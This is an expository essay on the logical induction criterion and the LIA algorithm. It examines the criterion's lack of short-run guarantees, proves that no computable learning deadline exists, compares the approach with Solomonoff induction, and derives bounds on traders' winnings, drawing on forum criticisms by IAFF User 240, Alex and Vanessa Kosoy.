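Even LIA can behave in this way. The algorithm works through a list of all the efficiently computable traders and takes the $k$th one into account from day $k$. The list can be in any computable order and may contain repeats, so someone could fill the first $10^{100}$ places with a trader that never trades. LIA gives a price of zero to any sentence that nobody is trading, so it would price everything at zero through day $10^{100}$. The proof that LIA meets the criterion still applies to this version.

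### What a track record can show

No finite record can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion. Suppose someone has watched a reasoner's prices for a million days. However good or bad those prices were, the reasoner will pass if it copies LIA from then on and fail if it instead always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents. Coherence is easier to test, because a single pair of inconsistent prices refutes it.

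Evidence about whether a reasoner meets the criterion has to come from its program. A mathematical proof shows that LIA does, but there is no general method for finding such proofs. To see why, suppose that for any computer program $M$ we define a market that copies LIA while $M$ is running and prices everything at zero forever if $M$ stops. This market meets the criterion exactly when $M$ never stops. A general test for the criterion would therefore determine which programs stop, which Turing proved no program can do.

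The criterion also cannot rank two reasoners by their records so far, even if one has assigned a million arithmetical claims probabilities close to their truth values and the other has got nearly all of them wrong.

Knowing which reasoners pass doesn't help much either. A version of LIA with a sensible list of traders that stops adding new ones after day $10^{100}$ fails the criterion, because on each later day some new trader can write down a logical truth too long for any of the old traders to mention, and buy it for nothing. Yet its prices are identical to LIA's for the first $10^{100}$ days, so anyone who needed probabilities within that time would prefer it to the late starter, which passes.

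In a forum discussion of the 2016 paper, a critic posting as IAFF User 240 objected that being told something is a logical inductor "tells me nothing about its finite-time properties". The critic compares two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the function to improve each guess, while the other method tries every fraction, one at a time, in an arbitrary order. Under suitable conditions both get as close to the answer as one likes, so a standard that requires only eventual success doesn't distinguish between them. This is a fair criticism of the criterion but less so of LIA, which might have good properties that don't follow from its being a logical inductor.

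Finally, the criterion does not help a reasoner decide what to believe today. Whatever price a mathematician puts on a conjecture today, some ways of continuing will meet the criterion and others will not, and the same is true on every later day. A rule that someone must give up smoking eventually, with no deadline, works the same way. Any single postponement is allowed, and only postponing for ever breaks the rule. The late starter could reach day $10^{100}$, put off starting for another $10^{100}$ days, and still meet the criterion.

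### Judging methods instead of moments

A defender can reply that the criterion is meant to assess a method of forming beliefs over all time, which Skyrms called an epistemic strategy, and that these complaints mistake it for a test of one day's opinions. On this view, someone who wants advice for today should choose a good method and apply it.

This reply explains why the criterion can't be used to judge a single day. It also at least partly answers the point about records, since a finite record is poor evidence about many properties of a program. But it doesn't deal with the late starter, which is a complete method and meets the criterion, as LIA does. A person who follows the defender's advice must still choose between the two, and LIA may price "1+1=2" at nearly a dollar while the late starter prices it at zero.

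Requiring a method to pass for every deductive process it might face would rule out programs that happen to suit just one, but not the late starter, which can copy LIA as run on whatever deductive process it receives.

The defender can also point out that a standard for the limit still rules out the market stuck at 50 cents, the reasoner who waits for a proof of every theorem, and anyone whose price for some sentence swings by a fixed amount for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues note that although a logical inductor may jump to unwarranted conclusions, "it always corrects these errors". A method that never corrects them is surely defective, so a standard that excludes such methods has some content.

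That seems right, and it is enough if the criterion is meant only as a necessary condition of rationality. But for every method the criterion excludes, it accepts another that behaves identically for $10^{100}$ days and then switches to LIA. Whatever is wrong with the excluded method during that time is equally wrong with the accepted one. Critics had already made much the same objection to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule for estimating long-run frequencies.

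The exclusions can still matter to someone designing a reasoner. Real designs don't usually contain a switch set for day $10^{100}$, so if a design fails the criterion, the cause is probably a flaw that operates from the start, such as an inability to represent some kind of pattern. Failure is therefore a useful warning, although inferring early trouble from eventual failure relies on what real designs are like as well as on the criterion. Passing is less informative, because a design can pass and still learn far too late.

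### Adding a short-run demand

The obvious remedy is to keep the criterion and add a requirement about finite times. IAFF User 240 accepts that the criterion plus "something else" might pick out a promising class of algorithms. The defender replies that any such addition needs its own justification, which the argument for non-exploitability doesn't provide.

The third premise of that argument allows any finite loss as part of learning, whereas a short-run standard would have to specify how much a reasoner may lose, to which traders, and by what day. Such a standard can't require that no trader win more than a dollar after day 1,000, because some trader will have written into it a digit of π that the reasoner doesn't know. If the standard protects the reasoner only from certain traders, its proponents have to explain why those traders matter. Measuring exploitability at a single time requires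 choices of this kind.

But some short-run demands are easy to justify. A reasoner should price a sentence at a dollar once the deductive process has released it, and its prices for $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" should add up to a dollar. If it breaks either rule, even a bookie who is just as logically ignorant can guarantee that it loses money. This argument doesn't rely on infinite winnings, and by its standard the late starter fails on the first day.

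These demands don't solve the problem. Consider a reasoner that switches to LIA on day $10^{100}$. Each day before then, it picks an arbitrary plausible world and is certain of everything true in it. Its prices respect every proof released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". No bookie can guarantee a profit from it using only those facts, because every bet at its prices breaks even in the world it has picked. So it satisfies the easy demands and meets the logical induction criterion. But before the switch, it is certain of many things it has no reason to believe, and it learns nothing from patterns among the theorems it has seen.

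To exclude this reasoner, a standard would have to require learning, within a reasonable time, from evidence that falls short of proof. The logical induction criterion requires such learning only in the long run, so the defender is right that a short-run requirement needs a separate argument. But needing that further requirement also counts against treating the criterion as a sufficient guide for reasoners who must form beliefs in finite time.

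## No computable deadline for learning

Requiring a reasoner to learn within a reasonable time means setting deadlines. The natural form would be a timetable that takes a theorem and a tolerance, say 5 cents, and gives a day after which the theorem's price stays within 5 cents of a dollar. Such a day exists for every theorem, because a logical inductor's price for each theorem tends to a dollar. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute this timetable for any logical inductor, however much computing the inductor does each day.

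### The proof

Let $P$ be a logical inductor for a consistent theory that is strong enough to describe how any program runs, such as Peano arithmetic. Suppose that $f$ takes a sentence $\phi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and returns a day, and that for every theorem $\phi$

$$P_n(\phi) > 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } n > f(\phi,\varepsilon).$$

The proposition is that no program computes $f$. When $\phi$ is not a theorem, $f$ must still return a number, which can be any number.

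Suppose there were a program for $f$. One could then take any sentence $\phi$ and run two searches side by side:

1. Go through all the proofs in the theory. If one of them proves $\phi$, answer "provable".
2. Go through all pairs of whole numbers $b$ and $n$. If $n > f(\phi, 1/b)$ and yet $P_n(\phi) \le 1 - 1/b$, answer "not provable".

The second search looks for a missed deadline. A computer can carry it out because the market is computable by definition and $f$ is computable by assumption.

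If $\phi$ is a theorem, its price meets every deadline, so the second search finds nothing and the first eventually finds a proof. If $\phi$ is not a theorem, the first search runs forever, so we need the second to finish. Non-dogmatism, the theorem that the final price of an unprovable sentence is below a dollar, guarantees that it does. Suppose the final price is 97 cents. With $b = 50$, the timetable requires a price above 98 cents on every day after $f(\phi, 1/50)$. The price tends to 97 cents, so it is below 98 cents on some later day, and the search finds that day.

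Together, the two searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable. No program can do that for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, so no program computes $f$.

### What non-dogmatism contributes

The proof fails without non-dogmatism. A reasoner that prices every sentence at a dollar from day 1 has a computable timetable, since every theorem has the right price immediately. But the second search would never finish for an unprovable sentence, because that sentence would also meet every deadline.

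A logical inductor can't behave like this. Just as one trader can buy more and more shares of an unrefuted sentence as its price falls towards zero, another can sell more and more shares of an unprovable sentence as its price rises towards a dollar. This seller risks less than a dollar in total. Since the deductive process never proves the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which the seller keeps everything it received, so its plausible winnings have no limit.

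The gap below a dollar can be extremely small. Garrabrant and colleagues show that each logical inductor has a positive constant $C$ such that the final price of any unprovable $\phi$ is at most

$$1 - C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)},$$

where $\kappa(\phi)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $\phi$. For a sentence that takes a thousand bits to describe, this bound allows a final price within about $C/2^{1000}$ of a dollar. The second search therefore has to try ever smaller tolerances.

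Even a rough timetable can't be computed, as a different argument shows. In the 2017 forum discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a participant whom others address as Alex considers a program that computes how long to wait for any given sentence's price to come close to its final value. If the program guaranteed a price within 25 cents of the final value, one could wait that long for each sentence and collect the ones then priced above 50 cents. The collection would contain every provable sentence, because their final price is a dollar, and no refutable sentence, because theirs is zero.

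No program can sort sentences in this way. If one could, the theory could describe the program, and there would be a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$G$ is not in the collection". If $G$ were in the collection, the program's steps would give a proof of this in the theory, which would refute $G$, but the collection contains no refutable sentences. If $G$ were not in the collection, the steps would likewise give a proof of that, and so of $G$, but the collection contains every provable sentence.

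Alex's argument rules out a timetable for all sentences, and a small change extends it to timetables for theorems alone. Suppose a program gave a deadline for each sentence, after which the sentence's price stays above 75 cents if it is a theorem. For any $\phi$, we can wait until the deadlines for $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" have both passed and their prices add up to less than $1.25. This eventually happens because the final prices add up to a dollar. If $\phi$ is provable, its price is then above 75 cents. If $\phi$ is refutable, "not $\phi$" is above 75 cents, so $\phi$ is below 50. Sorting sentences by whether they cost more than 50 cents at that point again gives the impossible collection.

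Any computable rule for how long to wait before trusting a price gives too short a wait for some theorem. For example, one might wait $10^{10^k}$ days before trusting the price of a sentence with $k$ symbols. Some theorem will still be priced at 75 cents or less on a day after its wait is over, since otherwise the rule would be a computable deadline for learning, and no such deadline exists.

### What the result leaves open

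The result also applies to patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a reasoner learns a list of theorems "in a timely manner" if, for every tolerance, there is a day $N$ after which the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ is within that tolerance of a dollar. They point out that this definition doesn't limit how large $N$ can be. A list may repeat one theorem forever, and learning it means keeping that theorem's price near a dollar. A program that computed $N$ for every list would therefore give a deadline for learning each theorem, which the result rules out. "Timely" means early compared with the proofs of the later theorems on the list, but the learning can still happen very late by any other measure.

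More computing power doesn't remove the limit, because a market that does a vast amount of work each day is still computable, so the proposition applies to it. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days those prices take to settle, but they leave quantifying it to later work. LIA's own running time isn't well defined without a fixed order for listing traders and fractions.

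The proposition allows computable deadlines for restricted classes of theorems. One such class consists of claims that a particular program prints 0 within a million steps. Running the program settles each claim, so one can compute a day by which the deductive process will have released the answer. One can also build a version of LIA that prices every released sentence at a dollar, because a trader gains nothing from a share that costs a dollar and is worth a dollar in every plausible world. That version has a computable deadline for learning all the true claims in this class. But the deadline is just the day of the proof, and logical induction was attractive because it learns theorems before they are proved.

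The proposition also doesn't limit how much money a trader can make. There could be a known cap on a trader's total winnings even if nobody can compute when the last of them will come. Such a cap would be a finite guarantee on the size of the losses, but not on when they end.

### The objection from computability

Alex concludes that the asymptotic nature of logical induction is a serious worry, because asymptotic results are encouraging only when the cases in which they hold also tend to have good finite results, and nobody can promise such results for logical induction, even in principle.

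Alex mainly compares logical induction with results in the theory of algorithms. An algorithm that takes about $n^{12}$ steps on an input of size $n$ needs $10^{24}$ steps for $n = 100$, which is hopeless, but its discovery is still a sign that a practical algorithm might exist. Now suppose there is a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm solves some problem. Nobody would take seriously the argument that the problem is probably easy in practice because an exponential-time algorithm for it has an asymptotic bound. Alex thinks logical induction is in roughly this second position, "but lifted from efficiency all the way up to computability".

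Alex also compares efficient approximations to logical inductors with randomised algorithms. A majority vote over a modest number of runs makes a randomised algorithm reliable if it is right at least two-thirds of the time, but it can take exponentially many runs if the algorithm is right only slightly more than half the time. If a problem had an algorithm of the weaker kind and provably none of the stronger kind, that algorithm would look promising but never become practical. Alex notes that proving such a problem exists would take an exciting advance in complexity theory. Efficient approximations to logical inductors could similarly get through each day's work quickly but never reach enough days for their prices to be accurate.

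One could answer that prices can be sensible long before they are close to their final values. For instance, they can match the frequency of truths on a list, or add up to a dollar across claims of which exactly one is true. Alex accepts that these properties are interesting and might make early prices trustworthy. But the theorems show only that prices will *eventually* have them, so the same problem remains.

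### Is it normal for a theory to be asymptotic?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning and forecasting, replies in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* that being asymptotic is not a special fault, since "this is true for half of theoretical computer science". In Kosoy's view, LIA was meant to prove that an algorithm with a certain set of asymptotic properties exists, not to be practical.

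Kosoy's example comes from statistical learning theory. One of its basic theorems is that a learner who picks whichever hypothesis in a class best fits the data will converge on the best hypothesis in the class if the class has finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit. Neural networks of a fixed size have finite VC dimension, but finding the best-fitting network is NP-hard. In practice people use gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, and Kosoy said that nobody knew why it worked. Kosoy hopes that logical induction also has efficient counterparts that work on some large natural class of problems.

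The example supports each side on a different point. It weakens Alex's comparison with hard problems, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and gradient descent does well on many cases that people care about. The lack of a computable deadline is also a worst-case result, which shows that some theorems have extraordinarily late deadlines but not that interesting ones do. However, the theorem about VC dimension gives an explicit number of examples that is enough for a chosen accuracy, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. A theory with finite guarantees is a poor precedent for one with only asymptotic guarantees.

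Kosoy also argues that any learner must be slow on some patterns. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until a very late day, nobody can tell them apart before then. People have this limitation too, and take longer to notice complex patterns than simple ones.

This shows only that no single deadline can work for every pattern. Alex's complaint was that one can't compute even a separate deadline for each, but Kosoy's idea can be developed into a reply. For any program $M$, let the sequence have a 0 for each day on which $M$ is still running and a 1 for every day from the day it stops. Suppose a forecaster eventually learns all such sequences. After seeing only zeros for some number of days $N_0$, it must always expect another 0, or it would never learn the sequence for a program that runs forever. So if $M$ stops on some day after $N_0$, the forecaster gets that day wrong, and its deadline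 for this sequence can't be earlier than that day. If one could compute the deadline from $M$, one could find out whether $M$ ever stops by running it until the later of $N_0$ and the deadline. No program can do this for every $M$, so the deadlines are uncomputable.

This argument doesn't assume anything about how the forecaster works, or even that it is computable. In the forum discussion, Kosoy told Alex that forecasting was a more interesting application of logical induction than formal logic, as if the worry applied mainly to logic. One participant in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* replied that the problem was, if anything, much more significant for forecasting. The sequences above show that uncomputable deadlines arise in forecasting even when no theorems are involved.

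### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues say LIA should be compared with Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's predictor weights every computable hypothesis about a sequence, favouring simpler ones, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. No computer can run it exactly, but its approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will be useful in the same indirect way.

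Solomonoff's theory is asymptotic in much the same sense. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges on every sequence that a program can compute, and this definition sets no deadline. Since Solomonoff's predictor learns all the sequences in the argument above, it has no computable deadline for learning them either. Anyone who rejects logical induction only because its deadlines are uncomputable should also reject Solomonoff induction.

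Solomonoff's theory has other finite guarantees, however. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the predictor does at least as well as any computable predictor apart from "a constant amount of error". The constant limits the total error, but not when it occurs.

Solomonoff's predictor also has an advantage for anyone who has to stop computing early. A program can produce rising estimates of the predictor's probabilities, and whenever it stops, its latest estimate is a lower bound on the true value. No program can do this for the final prices of a logical inductor, so the price on a given day is not a guaranteed bound on the final price. The final prices give positive probability to the complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, meaning consistent theories that contain its axioms and settle every sentence. A program that approximated these prices from below could be used to generate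 such a theory with positive probability, which is impossible. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem by giving these theories no probability, but this makes it less suited than a logical inductor to reasoning about arithmetic.

Another participant in the forum discussion argues that Solomonoff induction is worth studying even if it is never practical, because it has "all sorts of mathematical goodness", such as surprisingly equivalent definitions and optimality properties. The participant hopes that logical induction will turn out the same way. For example, Solomonoff's predictor depends only weakly on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Kosoy considered whether a version of LIA that favours simpler traders would be equally stable, but did not know. Mathematical structure is a reason to study a theory, but it is weaker evidence that reasoners *ought* to meet the theory's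 standard, unless the structure includes something like the equivalence between coherence and safety from Dutch books.

### Is the framework at fault?

IAFF User 240 thinks these defences miss the point, because the complaint is that the criterion is too weak, not that it is impractical. The 2016 paper introduced efficiently computable traders and the goal of not being exploitable by them, and nobody was obliged to accept these ideas as the right way to pose the problem. If they lead only to weak results, and the obvious stronger ones are out of reach, IAFF User 240 is inclined to see this as "a failure of the framework".

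Kosoy agrees that non-exploitability is too weak by itself, but thinks it was a necessary step towards stronger results. IAFF User 240 had compared the criterion to searching for a function's zero by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. Kosoy replies that proving such a search can succeed is trivial, whereas proving that any computable market could meet the criterion was hard. Kosoy also expects the construction behind LIA to have better properties than the criterion requires, just as Bayesian inference does more than its best-known convergence theorems guarantee.

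The uncomputable deadlines don't settle this dispute, because any sufficiently general learner has them and replacing the framework wouldn't remove them. But if LIA turns out to have good finite properties, those properties will be a reason to value LIA rather than the criterion, which the late starter also meets. IAFF User 240 similarly thinks that the ideas behind the construction might well lead to practical algorithms, but learning that they also guarantee non-exploitability would not have made the critic more or less optimistic.

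## Bounds on total loss instead of deadlines

If nobody can compute a deadline for learning, a limit on how much a reasoner loses before it learns might be the next best thing. The logical induction criterion doesn't set such a limit in advance, since it allows any finite loss. This is the central complaint of IAFF User 240, who signs as Rob and wrote the blog post discussed on the forum. The criterion depends only on whether the market ever closes a gap that a trader could profit from, not on how quickly it does so.

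### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

Let $e_k(n)$ be a reasoner's error on day $n$ on the $k$-th pattern it might learn. Under a *pointwise guarantee*, for every pattern $k$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a day after which $e_k(n)<\varepsilon$. Under a *uniform guarantee*, for every $\varepsilon$ there is a single day after which $e_k(n)<\varepsilon$ for all patterns. A reasoner that learns pattern $k$ on day $10^k$ satisfies only the pointwise guarantee, because on any given day it still has infinitely many patterns left to learn, having learned only six by day 1,000,000, for example.

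The theorems about logical inductors are pointwise, because each concerns one trader at a time. For example, a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call preemptive learning covers any efficiently computable list of sentences. If the reasoner will at some time price each sentence on the list at 70 cents or more, then from some day onwards it already prices the $n$th sentence at almost 70 cents or more on day $n$. This starting day depends on the list, and there may be no day by which the theorem has taken effect for every list.

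IAFF User 240's comparison with root-finding is about this missing information. Starting from 1, Newton's method for solving $x^2=2$ gives 1.5, 1.4167 and then 1.414216, and the last of these is within about two millionths of the answer. Near the answer, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Testing every fraction in an arbitrary order has no such rate, because the first $10^{100}$ fractions might all be larger than 5.

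### What one trader can enforce

Another participant in the discussion accepts that the guarantee is pointwise but thinks it is about as much as anyone could ask for, partly because a single efficient trader can check many things. It can look for proofs in several ways, or bet on a set of statistical patterns that grows every day.

For example, on day $n$ a trader can compare the prices of the first $n^2$ sentences with the prices of their negations, and bet against the pairs whose sums are furthest from a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of provability induction that covers this trader, because it allows the size of each order to depend on that day's prices. So for any tolerance, such as one cent, there is a day after which, on every day $n$, all $n^2$ pairs add up to within a cent of a dollar. If that day comes before day 1,000, then on day 1,000 this holds for a million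 pairs at once. This guarantee is stronger than the word "pointwise" suggests, although the theorem still doesn't identify the day when it takes effect.

The participant also argues that there can't be a uniform deadline for all traders, such as a day after which none can increase its money by more than 1%. A block of six digits of π that is too distant for anyone to calculate soon has a million possible values, and a sensible market that can't distinguish them will price each at about a millionth of a dollar. Some efficiently computable trader has the right value written into it and can turn one dollar into a million. There are always longer and more distant blocks, so this can happen on arbitrarily late days.

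For this reason the participant advises against treating every successful trader as a mistake by the market. One can instead ask for a formula that gives the most each trader can ever win. This is similar to a mistake bound in learning theory, which limits how many errors a learner makes but not when it makes them. LIA has a bound of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state it, but it follows from the steps of their construction.

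### How LIA sets its prices

LIA begins with a list that contains every efficiently computable trader. The list has one entry for each pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day $n$, the program runs for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, the trader does nothing that day.

LIA then limits the traders' losses by making, for each trader $k$ and each whole number $b$, a copy of the trader with a budget of $b$ dollars, which can never lose more than that. Suppose a copy with a budget of 1 dollar places an order for four shares at 50 cents. It could lose 2 dollars, so LIA halves the order. The copy then makes no further trades, even if its shares later pay out, because the original order put more than the budget at risk. Copies with larger budgets keep trading. LIA needs a copy for every budget because it can't determine in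 advance how much a trader has to risk to succeed.

Next, LIA adds the copies together into one trader. It multiplies the trades of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$, so the copy of trader 3 with a budget of 2 dollars trades at 1/32 of its normal size. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, which keeps the sum finite.

The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose only one sentence is for sale and the combined trader orders $3-5x$ shares when the price is $x$ dollars. At 60 cents it orders nothing, so LIA can use that price. If it instead orders $2-x$ shares, it buys at every possible price, so LIA sets the price at a dollar. A share can't be worth more than that, so the trader can't profit.

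With many sentences, each order may depend on all the prices, so it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that adjusts each price by adding the number of shares ordered, and then cuts the result off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range:

$$x_\phi \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ x_\phi+\text{shares of }\phi\text{ ordered at the prices }x)\big).$$

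This rule is continuous because traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, so it can't gain in any world.

These prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down exactly. LIA therefore goes through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever sentences are true. The total over all days is less than

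$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1 \text{ dollar}.$$

Proofs affect prices through the traders' budgets, not through the price search, which considers every assignment of truth values. Once the deductive process releases a sentence, a trader that bought it at a low price is richer in every world that is still plausible, so its budget lets it place larger orders and move prices further.

### The most that each trader can win

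Choose any day and any world that is plausible on that day. Let $w_{k,b}$ be the net worth in that world of the copy with place $k$ and budget $b$. The combined trader has gained less than a dollar, so

$$\sum_{k,b}2^{-k-b}\,w_{k,b}<1 .$$

The copies' budgets, scaled down by the same weights, add up to 2 dollars, because $\sum_k 2^{-k}=1$ and $\sum_b b\,2^{-b}=2$. Adding them to both sides gives

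$$\sum_{k,b}2^{-k-b}\,(b+w_{k,b})<3 .$$

One can picture this as a pot of money. The traders bring 2 dollars, the approximate prices let in less than one more, and the traders can only redistribute what is there. No copy loses more than its budget, so no term in the sum is negative. Each term must therefore be less than 3 by itself, which means that

$$b+w_{k,b}<3\cdot 2^{k+b}.$$

If trader $k$'s losses always stay below $b$ dollars, its copy makes the same trades as the original from day $k$ onwards, so the original can win at most $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars from those trades. For traders that risk less than a dollar, this limit is 6,144 dollars for the tenth trader and about $7.6\times10^{30}$ dollars for the hundredth.

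These figures are ceilings, not forecasts. To come close to its ceiling, a trader would have to win nearly the whole pot, including the budgets of almost all the other copies in the infinite list. Normally other traders would find the same opportunity and move the price first. The list also contains many trivially different programs for the same strategy, all of which push the price in the same direction.

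The bound excludes anything trader $k$ wins before day $k$. IAFF User 240 objects that on any given day, all but finitely many traders are still missing from the combined trader and have no effect on the prices. For traders that place small orders, this delay matters less than the weights. The hundredth trader, if it buys or sells at most one share a day, can win at most 99 dollars before it joins, a tiny fraction of its ceiling. A trader whose orders double every day could win far more in that time.

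### From dollars to mistakes

It is hard to judge how bad a loss of $7.6\times10^{30}$ imaginary dollars would be for a reasoner, so it helps to count mistakes instead. Suppose that an efficiently computable list contains only true sentences, and that the deductive process releases the $n$th one on day $n+1$. It counts as a mistake if the market prices the $n$th sentence at 90 cents or less on day $n$.

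One trader buys a single share at every mistake and makes at least 10 cents each time. If it is in tenth place, the ceiling is 6,144 dollars, so there can be at most about 61,000 mistakes from day 10 onwards.

A trader that reinvests its winnings gives a much better bound. Suppose it starts with a dollar and spends nine-tenths of its money each time the market makes a mistake. It buys shares at 90 cents or less, and they are soon worth at least as much as all the money it had before. Since it also kept one-tenth of that money, its wealth grows by at least 10% with each mistake. A trader in tenth place can never have more than 6,144 dollars, and $1.1^{92}$ is more than that, so the market can make at most 91 mistakes.

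| Place in the list | Ceiling | Mistakes possible, by the one-share trader | Mistakes possible, by the reinvesting trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | \$6,144 | about 61,000 | 91 |
| 100 | about \$$7.6\times10^{30}$ | about $7.6\times10^{31}$ | 746 |

With each place in the list, the ceiling doubles but the number of mistakes in the last column rises by only about seven. Even an astronomically high ceiling can therefore be a useful guarantee when the reasoner finds out quickly whether it was right.

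The 91 mistakes can come at any time. A forecaster predicting each day whether a program has stopped yet might make errors only on a few days around the stopping point. Its total error would be small, but nobody can compute from the program when those days will come. LIA can therefore have a computable bound on its losses even though no logical inductor has a computable deadline for learning.

The bound is far weaker when the answers arrive slowly. Suppose the $n$th sentence isn't released until day $2^n$. At a price of 90 cents, the patient trader from the argument for provability induction has made only 40 cents by day 65,536. The market could underprice these sentences for longer than anyone could wait, and this trader would still have made far less than 6,144 dollars. Logical induction was meant to help with sentences like these, which are proved long after we need an opinion about them.

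### Kosoy's inequality for forecasting

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, adapts the construction to forecasting. After each observation, a forecaster gives probabilities for the whole infinite future. Gamblers replace traders. A gambler's payoff is the bet's return minus the return the forecaster expected, so every bet is fair by the forecaster's probabilities. The forecaster *dominates* a gambler if the gambler can't make an infinite profit without also risking infinite debt. Kosoy proves that for any list of gamblers there is a forecaster that dominates all of them.

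The proof also uses budgets, weights and a fixed-point theorem. It ignores the amount of computation required, so it can use exact fixed points, at which the combined gambler never gains anything.

In the forum discussion, Kosoy pointed out that keeping track of the finite quantities in this proof gives a stronger result. Let $\xi(k)$ be the weight of gambler $k$ and $\zeta(c)$ the weight of budget $c$, with each set of weights adding up to 1. If gambler $k$'s losses have stayed below $b$ up to some day, then its winnings up to that day are at most

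$$\frac{\sum_{j,c}\xi(j)\,\zeta(c)\,c}{\xi(k)\,\sum_{c>b}\zeta(c)} .$$

The numerator is the average budget. The denominator is the gambler's weight multiplied by the share of the weight that goes to budgets larger than $b$. With LIA's weights, the average budget is 2 and the limit is $2\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars. LIA's own limit is $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars because its prices are only approximate.

The inequality applies on every finite day, so a finite record can show that it has been violated, which is impossible for the logical induction criterion. If the tenth gambler has risked less than a dollar and is 5,000 dollars ahead, the forecaster can't have been built in this way with these weights.

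The bound also depends heavily on the weights. In the paper, Kosoy gives the gambler in place $k$ a weight proportional to $1/k^2$ and a budget of $b$ dollars a weight proportional to $1/b^3$. The inequality then limits the hundredth gambler to about 134,000 dollars if it risks less than a dollar, compared with about $5\times10^{30}$ under LIA's weights. But no choice of weights can give every gambler a low limit. The weights must add up to 1, so fewer than a thousand gamblers can have a weight above one-thousandth, and only finitely many can have a limit below a million dollars.

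Kosoy called the inequality something like a bound on the number of mistakes and hoped for a result about the forecasts themselves. The 2017 paper concerns incomplete models, which describe some features of a sequence and leave the rest open. In one example, every second bit copies the bit before it and the other bits can be anything. Kosoy proves that the forecasts converge to any true incomplete model on a given list, but the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. Kosoy guessed in the discussion that the total gap between the forecasts and the model also has a bound, which depends on $\xi(k)$. For the copied bits, the argument about reinvesting already gives a bound of roughly this kind, because the forecaster sees each copied bit immediately.

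### Which traders should come first?

A trader's ceiling depends on its place in the list, and Garrabrant and colleagues allow any computable order. If someone fills the first $10^{100}$ places with a trader that never trades, every other trader has a ceiling above $2^{10^{100}}$ dollars, so the bound still holds but is useless. IAFF User 240 thinks that results that would show whether LIA-like methods are any good must concern a particular good order, because a result that holds for every order has to hold for the worst ones.

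The critic contrasts LIA with *structural risk minimisation*, Vladimir Vapnik's statistical method. Someone fitting a curve to data may not know whether to use a straight line, a quadratic or something more complicated. The method arranges the options into larger and larger classes and picks the class that best balances fitting the data against having a low VC dimension. In the limit, any order would work, because one would eventually reach the best class. With limited data, ordering by VC dimension is crucial, and it has a mathematical justification because the VC dimension appears in the formula for the expected error.

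Kosoy replies that this order is no less arbitrary than LIA's. One can take any list of hypotheses and let the $n$th class contain the first $n$ of them. Each class then contains the previous one, so its VC dimension can't be lower. The method's error bound depends on where the best hypothesis is on the list, just as a gambler's ceiling depends on $\xi(k)$. Fitting low-degree curves first works well because most real-world relationships are fairly smooth, not because of VC dimension.

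Kosoy seems to be right that an order always reflects a guess about which patterns are likely. The critic's comparison does show, however, that a late place in the order matters much more for LIA. To fit every possible labelling of $d$ examples, a class needs at least $2^d$ hypotheses. The first $2^{100}$ hypotheses in any list therefore have a VC dimension of at most 100, and the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to this dimension. LIA gives a trader in place $2^{100}$ a weight below $2^{-2^{100}}$, so even the bound from the reinvesting trader would allow about $10^{31}$ mistakes.

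This matters because even short programs come very late in a list of all strings ordered from shortest to longest. A 100-bit program is only about 12 characters of text, but about $2^{100}$ shorter strings come before it.

The obvious improvement is to give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. The weights add up to at most 1 if the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another. LIA can include every program of up to $n$ bits on day $n$, because it has no limit on its own computing time. The ceiling is then $3\cdot2^{\ell+b}$, and the table's figures for places 10 and 100 now apply to programs of 10 and 100 bits. A 100-bit program that reinvests limits the market to 746 mistakes on sentences that it can check the next day, instead of about $10^{31}$.

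IAFF User 240 doubted that one could compute an ordering by complexity. Kosoy answered that one can, as long as each program has a time limit. The length of the *shortest* program for a given strategy is uncomputable, but the weights depend only on the length of the listed program.

A program's length depends on the programming language. A program can be moved to another language by adding a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the change of language multiplies a trader's ceiling by at most $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. On promptly settled sentences, that allows about 7,300 extra mistakes for each pattern. The choice of language therefore greatly affects how useful the bounds are, though it doesn't change which patterns have a finite bound.

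Kosoy left open whether the prices themselves would be similar, noting that time limits complicate the question because translation also changes how long a program takes to run. Even a fixed set of weights doesn't determine the prices, because several lists of prices may leave the combined trader with nothing to gain. LIA uses the first one its search finds.

### Is the bound part of the criterion?

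The criterion implies that a trader with limited losses can win only a finite amount from any given logical inductor, but it doesn't imply any formula for that amount. For example, a trader could take one share of "1+1=2" on each day that its price is zero. A market that prices everything at zero for a million and one days and then switches to LIA's prices is still a logical inductor, by closure under finite perturbations, and the trader wins more than a million dollars from it. With a long enough initial period of zero prices, the trader's winnings would exceed any other fixed amount.

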